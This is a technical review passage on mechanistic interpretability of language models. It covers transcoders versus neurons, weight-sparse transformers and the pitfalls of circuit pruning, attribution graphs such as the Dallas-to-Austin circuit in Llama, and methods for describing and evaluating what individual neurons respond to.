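This is difficult to settle in an ordinary model because nobody knows what the correct features are. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small model in which the answer is known. Each of its MLP blocks has 8,192 neurons, but only the eight most active can affect the output at any token. Korznikov et al. trained an autoencoder and a transcoder on one block, each with 8,192 features and eight active at a time, so a perfect solution was possible. The average cosine similarity between a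 neuron's output vector and the closest learned vector was 0.709 for the transcoder and 0.465 for the autoencoder. Transcoders therefore seem better, but even under these ideal conditions, the one tested recovered the neurons only approximately.

### Training a model that is easier to trace

A third option is to train the model itself so that its own units are easier to follow. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers did this with small models trained on Python code by forcing most of the weights to be zero, which leaves each neuron with only a few connections. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

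The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible next tokens, such as whether to close a string with a single or double quote. For each task, they trained a mask to find the smallest circuit that still performed well with everything else mean-ablated. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that was equally good at predicting text.

The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its nodes are neurons and individual channels of the attention heads and residual stream. One neuron in an early MLP block is active on any opening quote. Another has a positive activation on double quotes and a negative one on single quotes. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening quote and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that signal determines which type of closing quote the model predicts.

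Another circuit determines whether to close a nested list with one bracket or two by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. If the unpruned model works this way, a long enough list should dilute the signal and cause mistakes. The unpruned model did fail on long nested lists, as did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence than the circuit's size because the researchers used the circuit to predict something new about the unpruned model.

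Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of similar ability, so this approach is unlikely to produce a frontier model. The researchers also trained a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate between their activations. When they edited the quote signal in the sparse model and translated the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to predict the other kind of quote. The effect was weaker on a second task.

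In February 2026, a replication with models trained on simple stories mostly confirmed that sparse models have smaller circuits, but raised serious doubts about the pruning method. One test required the model to predict "is" after a clause about a man and "when" after a clause about a woman. The full model has no reason to have learned this arbitrary pairing, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that predicted it with more than 95% accuracy. The circuit for the sensible pairing, "he" and "she", had about ten nodes.

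Pruning also changed how the remaining parts worked. One attention head focused on the person's name in the full model but attended equally to every token in the pruned one. The circuit still worked because the nodes the head copied from were active almost only on names. Another node was negative on female names in the pruned model but positive on male names in the full one.

The clearest failure involved prompts such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged", which should continue with "him". The sentences used for pruning always paired a man with a woman, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Only the first rule works when both people have the same gender. The full model got 81% of same-gender sentences right, but many pruned circuits got almost all of them wrong.

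The final normalisation is partly responsible, because it magnifies the few contributions that remain after pruning. Holding its divisor at the original value led to much larger circuits. This also improved results on same-gender sentences in one model but worsened them in another.

These tests used zero ablation, so they may overstate the problem for OpenAI's mean-ablated circuits. They also provide little evidence against sparse training itself. The main risk comes from searching directly for the smallest set of nodes that gives the right answer, because the search can exploit removals whose effects happen to cancel out. Methods that learn masks over ordinary neurons have the same risk. Ranking neurons by attribution score, as in the agreement experiment, is probably safer because it doesn't adjust the set to improve the answer.

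In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) tested sparse models without extracting circuits. They removed one weight at a time, had a language model write a short rule for when that weight matters, and checked the rule on new text. They found reliable rules for 15% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's code model and 9.6% in a sparse model of simple stories, compared with 1.5% in a dense version of the story model and 0.4% in Pythia 70M. Sparse training appears to help, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still have no reliable short description.

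Korznikov and colleagues' model limits active neurons instead of weights. Given descriptions of this model's neurons, a language model could tell examples that activated a neuron from those that didn't 87% of the time. The figure was 61% for neurons in a dense model with the same loss, and guessing would give 50%. Circuits for single predictions had a median of 12 neurons. These circuits warrant the same caution as OpenAI's because the researchers searched for sets of neurons that reproduced each prediction under zero ablation.

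### Which unit to use

Neurons are the sensible starting point for tracing a prediction in an existing model. They require no extra training, introduce no reconstruction error, and are available at every checkpoint for studying how a mechanism developed during training. In late layers, a transcoder would often learn much the same units.

Learned features are more useful than neurons for studying something rare and specific, such as a particular phrase, or when the important neurons have several unrelated roles. They may also help in early layers, where fewer features match single neurons. Per-layer transcoders are safer than cross-layer ones for finding intermediate steps. Shabalin and Piotrowski advise against transcoders with less than a fourfold expansion in width, which in practice rules out transcoders for mixture-of-experts models. They also recommend focusing mostly on features that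 recur when the transcoder is trained a second time, but few users of a published transcoder will have a second one to compare.

Sparse models are best for studying how a mechanism could work and for testing tracing methods against known units. They can explain an existing dense model only through bridges, which have so far worked on a couple of simple tasks.

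## Drawing the graph of neurons behind one prediction

A ranked list of neurons doesn't show which of them affect one another. Suppose neuron A activates neuron B, and B adds 1.0 to the logit of the answer. If B would have been inactive without A, both neurons get an attribution score of 1.0. Two neurons that each added 1.0 separately would get the same scores. An attribution graph distinguishes these cases because only in the first does it have an edge from A to B, weighted by how much of B's activation came from A.

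Arora and colleagues build such a graph for one prompt in five steps:

1. Add up the five highest logits for the next token. This total is the output to explain.
2. Score every node with RelP, using a baseline of zero. The score is the node's activation times its gradient in RelP's modified backward pass.
3. Keep the nodes whose scores are at least 0.5% of the total.
4. For each pair of remaining nodes, calculate how much the earlier one contributes to the later one, and convert the result into logits.
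5. Discard the weakest edges and draw what remains.

### Which neurons get into the graph

If the five logits add up to 100, a node needs a score of at least 0.5. As printed, the formula for this step would exclude every neuron that lowers the total, however strongly. But the paper's results on addition include neurons with average scores below −1%, so the researchers apparently used the absolute values of the scores.

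The cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, because adding 4 to every logit would raise it from 0.5 to 0.6 without changing any probabilities. A neuron with a score of 0.55 would then drop out of the graph.

On the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", 257 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct passed the 0.5% threshold. Ignoring signs, their scores add up to at least 128.5% of the total. The sum can exceed 100% because neurons along the same path all get credit for the same logits, as A and B did.

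Discarding most of a model's neurons can have little effect on its predictions. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) ablated the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the experts of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, on each forward pass, and the loss rose by only 2.9%. However, they chose neurons by activation rather than attribution, and the remaining 7.8% are still far too many to draw.

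### Edge weights and flow

Write aₛ for the activation of the earlier node (the source) and aₜ for that of the later one (the target). The edge weight has the same form as a RelP score, except that the backward pass starts from the target neuron instead of the logits:

edge weight = aₛ × ∂aₜ/∂aₛ

Suppose the source has an activation of 2.0, the target has an activation of 4.0, and the gradient is 0.5. The edge weight is 1.0, so the source accounts for a quarter of the target's activation.

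That is hard to compare with other edges, because a large activation in one neuron may matter less to the answer than a small one in another. Arora and colleagues therefore convert each edge weight into what they call attribution flow:

flow = (edge weight / aₜ) × score of the target

If the target's score is 2.0 logits, the flow is 0.25 × 2.0 = 0.5 logits. That is 0.5% of a total of 100 logits.

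Dividing by aₜ also works when a gated neuron's activation is negative. If the target's activation is −4.0 and the edge weight is −1.0, the source still accounts for a quarter of the activation, and the flow is still 0.5. A negative flow means that the source either weakens a neuron that supports the output or strengthens one that opposes it. The target's score is positive in the first case and negative in the second.

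One backward pass from a target gives the gradients for all earlier nodes. A graph of 257 nodes therefore needs at most 257 backward passes, even though it has 32,896 pairs of nodes. Arora and colleagues' code runs these passes one after another, which leaves much of the hardware idle.

### Why the gradient stops at the MLP blocks in between

A neuron in layer 5 can affect a neuron in layer 20 directly, or through neurons in layers 6 to 19. An ordinary gradient includes all these routes, which causes double counting. Suppose neuron A contributes 1.0 to neuron C directly and also activates neuron B, which contributes 2.0 to C and would be inactive without A. The 2.0 is then counted once for A and again for B.

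| Edge | Ordinary gradient | Gradient stopped at MLP blocks in between |
|---|---|---|
| A → C | 3.0 | 1.0 |
| B → C | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Sum | 5.0 | 3.0 |

C's activation is only 3.0, so the ordinary gradient counts the route through B twice. Arora and colleagues avoid this double counting by treating the outputs of the intermediate MLP blocks as constants in the backward pass. The edge from A to C then measures only direct influence, and the path A → B → C appears as two edges. In a model without constant terms, such as Llama 3.1, the direct contributions of all earlier neurons and the token embeddings add up exactly to the target's activation.

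"Direct" here means that the influence passes through no other MLP neuron. It may still pass through attention heads, so a neuron at "Dallas" can have an edge to a neuron at the final position.

Stopping the gradient can hide indirect effects when the graph leaves neurons out. If A affects C only through a hundred neurons that are each too weak to pass the threshold, A and C will look unconnected. Adding up the edges into C shows how much is missing. If they account for only 30% of C's activation, the other 70% comes from neurons or token embeddings outside the graph.

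### Testing the edges

Arora and colleagues tested their edges on the four subject-verb agreement tasks. They started with the 1,000 highest-scoring neurons, calculated the flow between each pair, and kept only the largest flows. They then removed any neuron that had lost all its incoming edges or all its outgoing ones. They compared three methods: RelP with stopped gradients, RelP without stopped gradients, and integrated gradients with ten steps.

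RelP with stopped gradients gave the best results at every size. It reached over 80% faithfulness with about 100,000 edges, which the paper describes as 10% of the candidates. But the paper also gives a maximum of 500,000 candidates, which is correct for 1,000 neurons (1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500) and would make 100,000 edges at least 20%. The 10% would be correct if the researchers had counted each pair in both directions, which gives about a million candidates, or if they had kept only 50,000 edges.

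Either way, this is far too many edges to look at. With 100,000 edges among 1,000 neurons, each neuron has an average of 100 incoming edges. Faithfulness is also lower than with about 200 neurons selected by score alone, which were near-perfect on the same tasks.

The test seems to check the edges only indirectly, because it replaces neuron activations. If two neurons stay in the circuit, the first can still affect the second after the edge between them has been discarded. The result is therefore good evidence that direct flows help select neurons, but weaker evidence that each edge has the right weight.

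### The Texas circuit

For the question about Dallas, Arora and colleagues started the model's reply with "Answer:", so that the next token would be the answer itself. From the 257 neurons in the graph, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups:

| Group | Neurons | Layers (0 to 31) | Examples from the descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | 2 | 0 and 5 | Mainly Houston; various places in Texas |
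| State | 6 | 0 to 21 | "State" in English or several languages; statehood |
| Capital | 6 | 3 to 20 | "Capital" in English or several languages; Washington, D.C. |
| Texas | 2 | 6 and 21 | Texas |
| Say a capital | 4 | 17 to 23 | The word "capital" |
| Say Austin | 3 | 30 and 31 | Words ending in "un" |

The descriptions came from a database published in *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024), which covers every neuron in this model. Each neuron has separate descriptions for positive and negative activations. For example, L23/N8079− means neuron 8079 in layer 23 when its activation is negative.

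The order of the layers roughly fits a chain from Dallas to Texas to Austin. However, the group names describe some of the neurons poorly. One of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and the description of one "say Austin" neuron is about words ending in "un".

The researchers then steered each group by multiplying its activations by a constant α between −4 and 4. A value of 0 switches the neurons off, while −4 reverses the sign of their activations and makes them four times as large. Steering changed the model's top prediction for five of the six groups, in ways that matched their supposed roles. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capital of a different state. This is better evidence for the group's role than a wrong answer alone, because the intervention changed which state the model used but left the step from state to capital intact.

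Steering the "state" group didn't change the top prediction. Its six neurons may still have changed the probabilities, or other neurons may have compensated for them. The word "state" may also matter little here, since "capital" and "Dallas" already point to Austin. The group's attribution scores don't rule this out, because they measure support for the five leading candidates together. A neuron can therefore score highly without favouring Austin over the other four.

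The researchers chose a single α for each group. Raising activations to as much as four times their normal size can disrupt a model in many ways, so a comparison with random groups of neurons, steered just as strongly, would make the five successes more convincing.

### One neuron across 50 questions

The highest-scoring neuron in the "say a capital" group is L23/N8079−. According to its description, it responds to the word "is" in text about state capitals. Arora and colleagues steered it alone on 50 questions of the same kind, using nine values of α from 0 to 2. For each value, they recorded the probabilities of the capital, the state and the city named in the question (Austin, Texas and Dallas in the original example).

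In most of the questions, steering this one neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state. The group came from a single question, so the other 49 questions are a reasonable test of whether the neuron has the same role elsewhere. Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* describes the same change in a graph of learned features, where suppressing the features for "capital" on the Dallas prompt led to the answer "Texas".

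This neuron can't be where the model stores the capitals, because it only ever adds a multiple of one fixed vector and so can't supply Austin for one question and Sacramento for another. More likely, it favours capitals in general over states, or helps activate later neurons that promote the particular city. The result suggests that the model has the state available as a possible answer before it arrives at the capital.

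### What the graph leaves out

Because RelP freezes attention weights, the graph can't show why an attention head attended to "Dallas". Neuronpedia, a public website for exploring models' internals, has a newer viewer for Qwen3 1.7B that partly addresses this limitation. It replaces attention heads with learned units and lists the pairs of features that make each unit attend from one position to another. However, its nodes are learned features, so it doesn't explain attention in terms of neurons.

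Arora and colleagues also removed 12 neurons from the graphs by hand, each in a different layer. These neurons appeared for every dataset and at many token positions, so they seemed to add nothing specific to any task. Leaving them out makes the graph easier to read, but they still contribute to the model's output. Because the gradient stops at intermediate MLP blocks, any path through one of the 12 also disappears from the graph.

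Picking neurons by their descriptions is a bigger problem. The 23 neurons in the Texas circuit are 9% of the 257 that passed the threshold. The six groups match those that Anthropic had found with learned features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but the researchers already knew those groups when they sorted the neurons. With 257 neurons to choose from, some would probably fit the groups even if the model worked differently.

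Descriptions can also miss a neuron's role, because they are based on the text that activates the neuron and not on what it adds to the output. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found a neuron in the same Llama model that promotes "John" in two unrelated facts, one about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron's description, from the same database, doesn't mention John, so anyone searching a graph by description for neurons that promote "John" would miss it.

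A graph also describes only one prompt, so it can't show whether a neuron has the same role in others. When many similar prompts are available, researchers can check this from the attribution scores, without descriptions of the neurons. Arora and colleagues scored neurons on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and looked for those whose scores depended on the last digit of the answer. For each neuron and digit, they calculated the probability that the neuron scores higher on a random sum ending in that digit than on a random sum ending in any other. A neuron unrelated to the digit would get 0.5.

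For every digit from 0 to 9, at least one neuron reached 0.9. The clearest case, L21/N10677−, reached 0.999 for sums ending in 1. It accounted for, on average, 2.40% of the total logits on those sums and 0.04% on the rest. Its description is about the word "and" in lists, so a search by description would have missed it too.

As a check, the researchers repeated the search with remainders that should be irrelevant to decimal addition, such as the remainder after dividing by 3 or 7. The values stayed between 0.4 and 0.6. The results for the tens digit were less clear, and the neurons involved may track the approximate size of the sum instead.

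Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons activate a given neuron, and which later neurons use its output, across many contexts. They group these small graphs into "modes", the distinct roles the neuron plays. Most of the neurons they studied had either one mode or one that mattered far more than the others. If this holds in other models, a neuron's role in one graph will often predict its role in another, although the prediction could be wrong when the neuron plays a rare second role.

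All of this falls far short of fully explaining a model. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted its focus away from fully understanding models' mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and toward research that could help with safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) had described a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

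It has become more important to detect steps that a model doesn't write out, such as Texas. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partial tracing can still be useful here, because a graph can reveal one such step without explaining the whole model.

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of parameters, though he presents his broader view of neural networks as a working hypothesis. Even if he is right, researchers would still have to work out how thousands of neurons combine on each prompt.

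### Tools for viewing graphs

Few of the available tools draw edges between neurons. *LM Transparency Tool* (Tufanov, Hambardzumyan and colleagues, 2024) introduces a tool for models such as GPT-2, OPT and Llama 2 that draws the residual stream at each token position and layer. The tool connects these points through the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most to the prediction, and the user can adjust the threshold for what to include.

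Clicking on an MLP block shows the neurons that contributed most at that step, and clicking on a neuron shows the tokens it promotes and suppresses. In one example, a small OPT model completes the end date of a war that began in 1732, and the block in layer 10 promotes numbers greater than 32. The tool ranks neurons by contribution rather than activation, which is the right choice because the most active neurons are often irrelevant to the answer. But it only lists the neurons under their block, so a user can't see which earlier neurons activated them.

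Transluce, the research lab of Arora and colleagues, has published the code for their method, which does calculate edges between neurons. It is the natural choice for building a graph like the Texas one. For Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the graph's labels can come from the database of neuron descriptions.

*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) presents ELIA, a web application for people without a background in interpretability. It is built around the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. ELIA's circuit graph looks similar to a neuron graph, but its nodes are features from a small cross-layer transcoder with 512 features per layer. A second language model labels the features and writes an explanation of the graph.

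| Tool | Nodes in the graph | Information about neurons | Edges between neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| LM Transparency Tool | Residual stream at each position and layer | Top contributors in each MLP block, with the tokens they promote and suppress | No |
| Transluce's circuits code | MLP neurons at each position | Attribution scores | Yes |
| ELIA | Learned features | None in the circuit graph | No |

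ELIA also checks its written explanations automatically, and 297 of 308 claims about circuits (96%) passed. Some of these checks are weak, because the model that wrote the explanation also judges whether its more general claims are plausible. For example, it approved a statement that early layers "lay the groundwork" partly because this fits a general belief about early layers, which is not evidence about what happened on the prompt.

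Eidt and Feldhus tested the application on 18 computer science students. Even those new to language models answered 95% of the comprehension questions correctly, but the study had no comparison group without the explanations. The main circuit graph often overwhelmed the students with information. They preferred a view that let them explore a small part of the graph at a time.

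## Describing what activates a neuron and what it does

The neuron descriptions in OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* (2023) cover the text that activates a neuron but not the neuron's effect on the output. The paper illustrates this limitation with a hypothetical neuron that is active on full stops. Such a neuron might help the model capitalise the next word or keep count of sentences.

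A short description of a neuron can easily merge what activates it with what it does. A "plural neuron" could be active on plural nouns, promote plural verbs, or both, and someone tracing why a model predicts "are" after "The parents" needs to know which. The neuron's output weights partly reveal its effect. Finding out what activates it requires examples of text or tracing back through earlier layers.

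### Turning examples into a rule

The usual way to study what activates a neuron is to collect the texts on which it is most active and look for a pattern. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, automated this by turning the texts into a rule that predicts when the neuron will be active. Suppose a neuron's activation is 4.0 on "tea" in a long text that contains "a cup of tea". The method works like this:

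1. **Collect.** Take the texts from the training data with the highest activations.
2. **Prune.** Start with the most active token alone, then add the tokens before it one at a time until the activation is at least half its original value. If "tea" gives 0.8, "of tea" 1.2 and "cup of tea" 3.0, stop at "cup of tea".
3. **Measure importance.** Replace each remaining token with padding and calculate the share of the activation that disappears. If replacing "cup" lowers the activation from 3.0 to 0.6, the importance of "cup" is 1 − 0.6/3.0 = 0.8. If replacing "of" lowers it only to 2.7, the importance of "of" is 0.1.
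4. **Substitute.** Use DistilBERT, a small model that fills in missing words, to suggest replacements for each important token. Keep those that preserve at least half the activation. "Mug of tea" might give 2.4 and stay, while "price of tea" gives 0.5 and goes.
5. **Build a tree.** Put "tea" at the top and add the preceding tokens in reverse order, with a wildcard in place of each unimportant one. At the end of each path, store the activation as a share of the neuron's maximum.

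This kind of tree is called a trie. To predict activations on new text, the program compares each token with the top of the tree, then works backwards through the preceding tokens for a matching path. Here it would predict activation on "mug of tea", and also on "cup with tea" because of the wildcard. *N2G* (2023), a shorter paper on the same method, used an importance of 0.75 as the cut-off for a wildcard.

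The method was tested on every neuron in a six-layer model with 3,072 neurons per layer. The model uses SoLU, an activation function that discourages many neurons in a layer from being active at once, which should make each neuron easier to interpret. For each neuron, ten of the 20 texts that activated it most were used to build the tree and the other ten to test it. A neuron counted as firing on a token if its activation exceeded half its maximum.

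Precision is the share of predicted firings that were real, and recall is the share of real firings that the tree predicted. F1 combines the two, with 1 as a perfect score. One baseline listed the tokens that had activated the neuron and ignored their context. The other also required the five preceding tokens to match.

| Method | First layer: precision | Recall | F1 | Last layer: precision | Recall | F1 |
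|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron to Graph | 0.67 | 0.84 | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| Token alone | 0.45 | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.27 |
| Token and five before it | 0.97 | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.28 |

Neuron to Graph had the highest F1 in every layer, but the scores fell steadily with depth. Neurons in later layers tend to need more context and respond to broader ideas that many words can express, while the tree matches only specific tokens. One neuron in the fifth layer depended partly on the presence, at varying distances, of "idae", the ending of animal family names such as Gekkonidae. Each wildcard stands for exactly one token, so the tree can miss "idae" at a distance that didn't occur in the examples.

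The trees are easier to search than written descriptions. Foote and colleagues searched for trees with the same token in both the context and the activating position, and found a neuron that is active on repeated sequences of almost any kind. They also found 60 pairs of neurons with nearly identical trees. One neuron's tree had three unconnected parts, for a Dutch phrase, a Swedish phrase and variations on the English "a fun, over the top". This neuron is clearly polysemantic, even though SoLU is supposed to make such neurons less common.

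The test used only texts from each neuron's top 20, so it provides little evidence about text that activates the neuron only moderately. Ordinary models probably have more neurons with several unrelated roles. Even a perfect tree would not describe how the neuron affects the output.

### Written descriptions and simulated activations

In OpenAI's method, GPT-4 read the texts that most activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. GPT-4 then simulated the neuron by using only the description to predict its activation on each token of some other text. For example, if the description is "phrases indicating due dates", GPT-4 should predict high activations on "due September 1st" and low ones elsewhere. The description's score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

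OpenAI used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL. More than 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, but the vast majority scored poorly, and the average was about 0.15. GPT-4's descriptions were also worse than those written by people.

Choi and colleagues used a similar approach to build their database for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, but generated many candidate descriptions for each neuron:

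1. Find the texts with the highest activations in a large collection of chats and web pages.
2. Highlight the most active tokens in 10 to 20 of these texts and have a fine-tuned version of GPT-4o mini write 25 descriptions.
3. Have a fine-tuned Llama model predict activations from each description on new text, consisting of 20 highly activating passages and five random ones.
4. Keep the description with the highest score.

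Candidate descriptions of the same neuron can differ greatly. In a sample of five for one neuron in the last layer, a vague description of technical terms and documentation scored 0.01, and one listing word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB" scored 0.86. Describing all 458,752 neurons cost about $21,000, or less than five cents each.

On 100 random neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average, compared with 0.55 for a human expert's. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron, while the automatic method had 25 attempts. The simulator had also been trained on automatic descriptions, which could have raised their scores. With a simulator not trained on them, the averages were 0.38 for the automatic descriptions and 0.34 for the expert's. The automatic descriptions therefore seem about as good as the expert's, but a score of 0.61 means little unless we know which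 simulator produced it.

The choice of text is the more serious problem for tracing. Choi and colleagues note that neurons with high attribution scores on a prompt can have activations well below their top range. The description of such a neuron might fit the texts that activate it most but not the prompt under study. They also found "bible" neurons that were active on text unrelated to the Bible, possibly because of superposition.

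### How a convincing description can be wrong

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) reports units in BERT whose most activating sentences had an obvious theme in one dataset but a different theme in another. Someone who used only one dataset would have confidently described such a unit incorrectly.

The experiment used the ten most activating sentences from each of four datasets, according to the survey *Interpretability in Activation Space Analysis of Transformers* (2023). The survey lists three causes that the original researchers proposed: peculiarities of each dataset, mistakes by the people looking for patterns, and the fact that similar sentences lie close together in BERT's embedding space. Because of this closeness, the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction may resemble one another, whether or not the model uses that direction.

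The units were coordinates of BERT's final vectors, not neurons in an MLP block, so the problem may be less severe for neurons. Using several kinds of text, as Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend, is still a sensible precaution.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested OpenAI's descriptions in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They randomly sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 descriptions that had scored at least 0.8, the top 0.6%. For each, they generated sentences containing words that fit the description and collected text on which the neuron was active. They counted any activation above zero as active.

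The descriptions had a precision of 0.64, so the neurons were inactive on more than a third of the words that fit their descriptions. Recall was 0.50, so half of the text that activated the neurons didn't fit. For example, a "days of the week" neuron was active in a sentence about Wednesday and one about Philadelphia, but not in one about Thursday. The average F1 was 0.56, compared with zero for descriptions paired with random neurons. Counting even very weak activations probably lowers recall, but it can't explain why the neuron was inactive in the Thursday sentence.

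The simulation score was almost useless for telling good descriptions from bad ones within this group. Its correlation with F1 was −0.1. The narrow range of scores makes a strong correlation less likely, but Huang and colleagues also show how a wrong description can get a perfect score.

Suppose a neuron is active only on "2000" but its description is "years 2000 and 2001". OpenAI's score used five highly activating texts and five random ones. The activating texts all contain "2000", so the simulator gets them right. If 1% of texts contain "2001", the chance that at least one of the five random texts does is 1 − 0.99⁵, or about 5%, so the test doesn't reveal the mistake the other 95% of the time.

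The research group EleutherAI illustrates the same criticism with a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't". The description "the word 'stop'" is too broad, but a simulator that marks every "stop" can still get a high correlation. A better test would include other uses of "stop".

The wording of a description can also be too vague to test. More than 30% of OpenAI's descriptions contain the phrase "related to". With a description like "pizza and related food items", it isn't clear whether the neuron should be active on "lasagne" or "mozzarella". Huang and colleagues suggest that a programming language might be a better medium for descriptions. The trees from Neuron to Graph are closer to this, but they can't describe broad concepts.

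### Descriptions as a guide to what neurons do

Huang and colleagues also tested whether the descriptions help find neurons that affect the output. They chose tasks that depend on a concept, such as naming a country's capital, and gathered neurons whose descriptions mentioned that concept. They then swapped these neurons' activations between two prompts and checked whether the answer changed to match. If the neurons encode the country, replacing their activations on a prompt about Canada with those from a prompt about France should change the answer from Ottawa to Paris.

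Neurons chosen by description did no better than random ones on any task except numbers. Neurons whose activations correlated with the relevant words on the test prompts did much better, and in the first layer, the top 20% of them accounted for about 80% of the effect. Relevant neurons evidently existed, but the descriptions were a poor way to find them.

This result is better evidence against using descriptions of neurons' inputs to decide which neurons to edit than it is against the accuracy of those descriptions. A neuron could be active on every country name, as described, and have nothing to do with retrieving capitals.

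Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron produced the expected answer. Later researchers found influential single neurons, such as the one that switches Llama's answer from a capital to a state, but they ranked neurons by their effect on the output before reading the descriptions.

Researchers can also score a description by the effects of an intervention. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, apply intervention scoring to learned features and find that it can explain features that other scoring methods miss. A feature with no clear theme in the text that activates it may still have a clear effect on the text that follows.

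### Tracing activation back to attention heads

A description of the text that activates a neuron doesn't explain how the neuron gets its input. Information from earlier tokens can reach it only through attention heads. Neo, Cohen and Barez (2024), in *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers*, looked for the heads that activate "next-token neurons". These are neurons in late layers whose output vectors strongly favour one token, like the " an" neuron in GPT-2 Large.

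They collected the 20 prompts that most activated each neuron and shortened them while keeping at least 80% of the activation. On each prompt, they scored every earlier head by the dot product of its output and the neuron's input vector, as in the search for query neurons. They called a head active if its score was more than two standard deviations above the average.

Different attention heads can activate the same neuron in different contexts. For a neuron that promotes "as", one head was active on "will be available as early as" but not on "whatever he wants so long as". For a neuron that promotes "number", one head was active on rankings, such as "peaked at number one", and another on identification numbers, such as "passport number". Describing either neuron only by the token it promotes would omit which heads activate it in which contexts.

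To see how common this is, Neo and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the prompts on which a head was active with those on which it wasn't, and describe the difference. GPT-4 then used its description to classify ten new prompts. Guessing would score about 0.5. The average for GPT-2 Large was only 0.575, and it was 0.558 for randomly chosen late neurons, so the clear examples are not typical. GPT-4 also failed to recognise heads that were active when a phrase was repeating. Each of those prompts repeated a different phrase, so they had no words in common.

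Zeroing an attention head lowered the probability of the neuron's token more on prompts where the head was active. The difference was statistically significant in all three sizes of GPT-2 tested, but the changes in probability were small. Other heads may provide the same signal or compensate for the loss.

### Finding context neurons from the weights

Any collection of examples may be unrepresentative. Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, avoids most of this risk for some first-layer neurons in GPT-2 Small by calculating their response from the weights.

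The main obstacle is the softmax in attention. The weight on a token is exp(its score) divided by the sum of exp(score) over all the tokens, so each token's effect depends on the rest of the text. But six heads in the first layer spread their attention over hundreds of tokens, and their scores depend only weakly on which tokens these are. With so many terms, the sum stays fairly stable from one ordinary text to another. Gibson measures it on a single "calibration text" and then treats it as a constant. The six heads' combined contribution to a neuron's input becomes a weighted sum over the text:

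contribution ≈ w₁ × c(token 1) + w₂ × c(token 2) + …

Each weight w depends only on position, and c(token) comes from the model's weights and the calibration constants. If a text has 200 tokens with equal weights of 1/200, and ten of them have c = 8 while the rest have c = 0, the contribution is 10 × 8 / 200 = 0.4. Sorting the vocabulary by c puts the tokens that activate the neuron when they appear nearby at the top, just as sorting by output weights does for the tokens the neuron promotes.

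This revealed more than 100 neurons sensitive to the surrounding text. Neuron 704 has "UK", "favour", "centre" and "programme" near the top of its list and "color", "mom", "Texas" and "program" near the bottom. It therefore seems to distinguish British and Commonwealth English from American English. It was inactive on the calibration text, so that text can't have produced its apparent role. Other neurons respond to astronomy, religion or computer code.

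Across 1,000 web texts, the approximation had a median correlation of 0.95 with the true contribution of the six heads. It was less accurate for unusual text. On the Bible, for example, it underestimated the heads' contribution to a religion neuron because the Bible has an atypical share of common words like "the" and "of".

The high correlation applies only to the input from these six heads, and a neuron's activation also depends on the current token and the other heads. More importantly, the method works only in the first layer, and it doesn't transfer easily to models with rotary position encoding, which Llama and most other current models use. In those models, a head's preference for one token over another can change with position.

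### ADAG: describing inputs and outputs separately

Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, return to the neurons in a traced graph and describe both sides of each one. For a neuron with activation a on a given prompt, they calculate two lists of numbers, called attribution profiles:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂a/∂xᵢ

output contribution to candidate j = a × ∂(logit j)/∂a

Here xᵢ is the embedding of token i, and the gradients come from RelP. The first list shows how much of the neuron's activation comes from each token in the prompt. The second shows how much the neuron adds to the logit of each leading candidate for the next token, including its effects through later layers. For the Dallas question, a neuron might get most of its activation from "Dallas" and raise the logit of "Austin" by 0.8 and that of "Texas" by 0.3.

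The lists of what activates a neuron and what it affects both include information that the usual evidence misses. Top-activating examples highlight the token where a neuron is active, but the words that caused the activation may be far away. The list of tokens computed from the neuron's output weights covers only its direct effect on the prediction and leaves out its effects through later layers.

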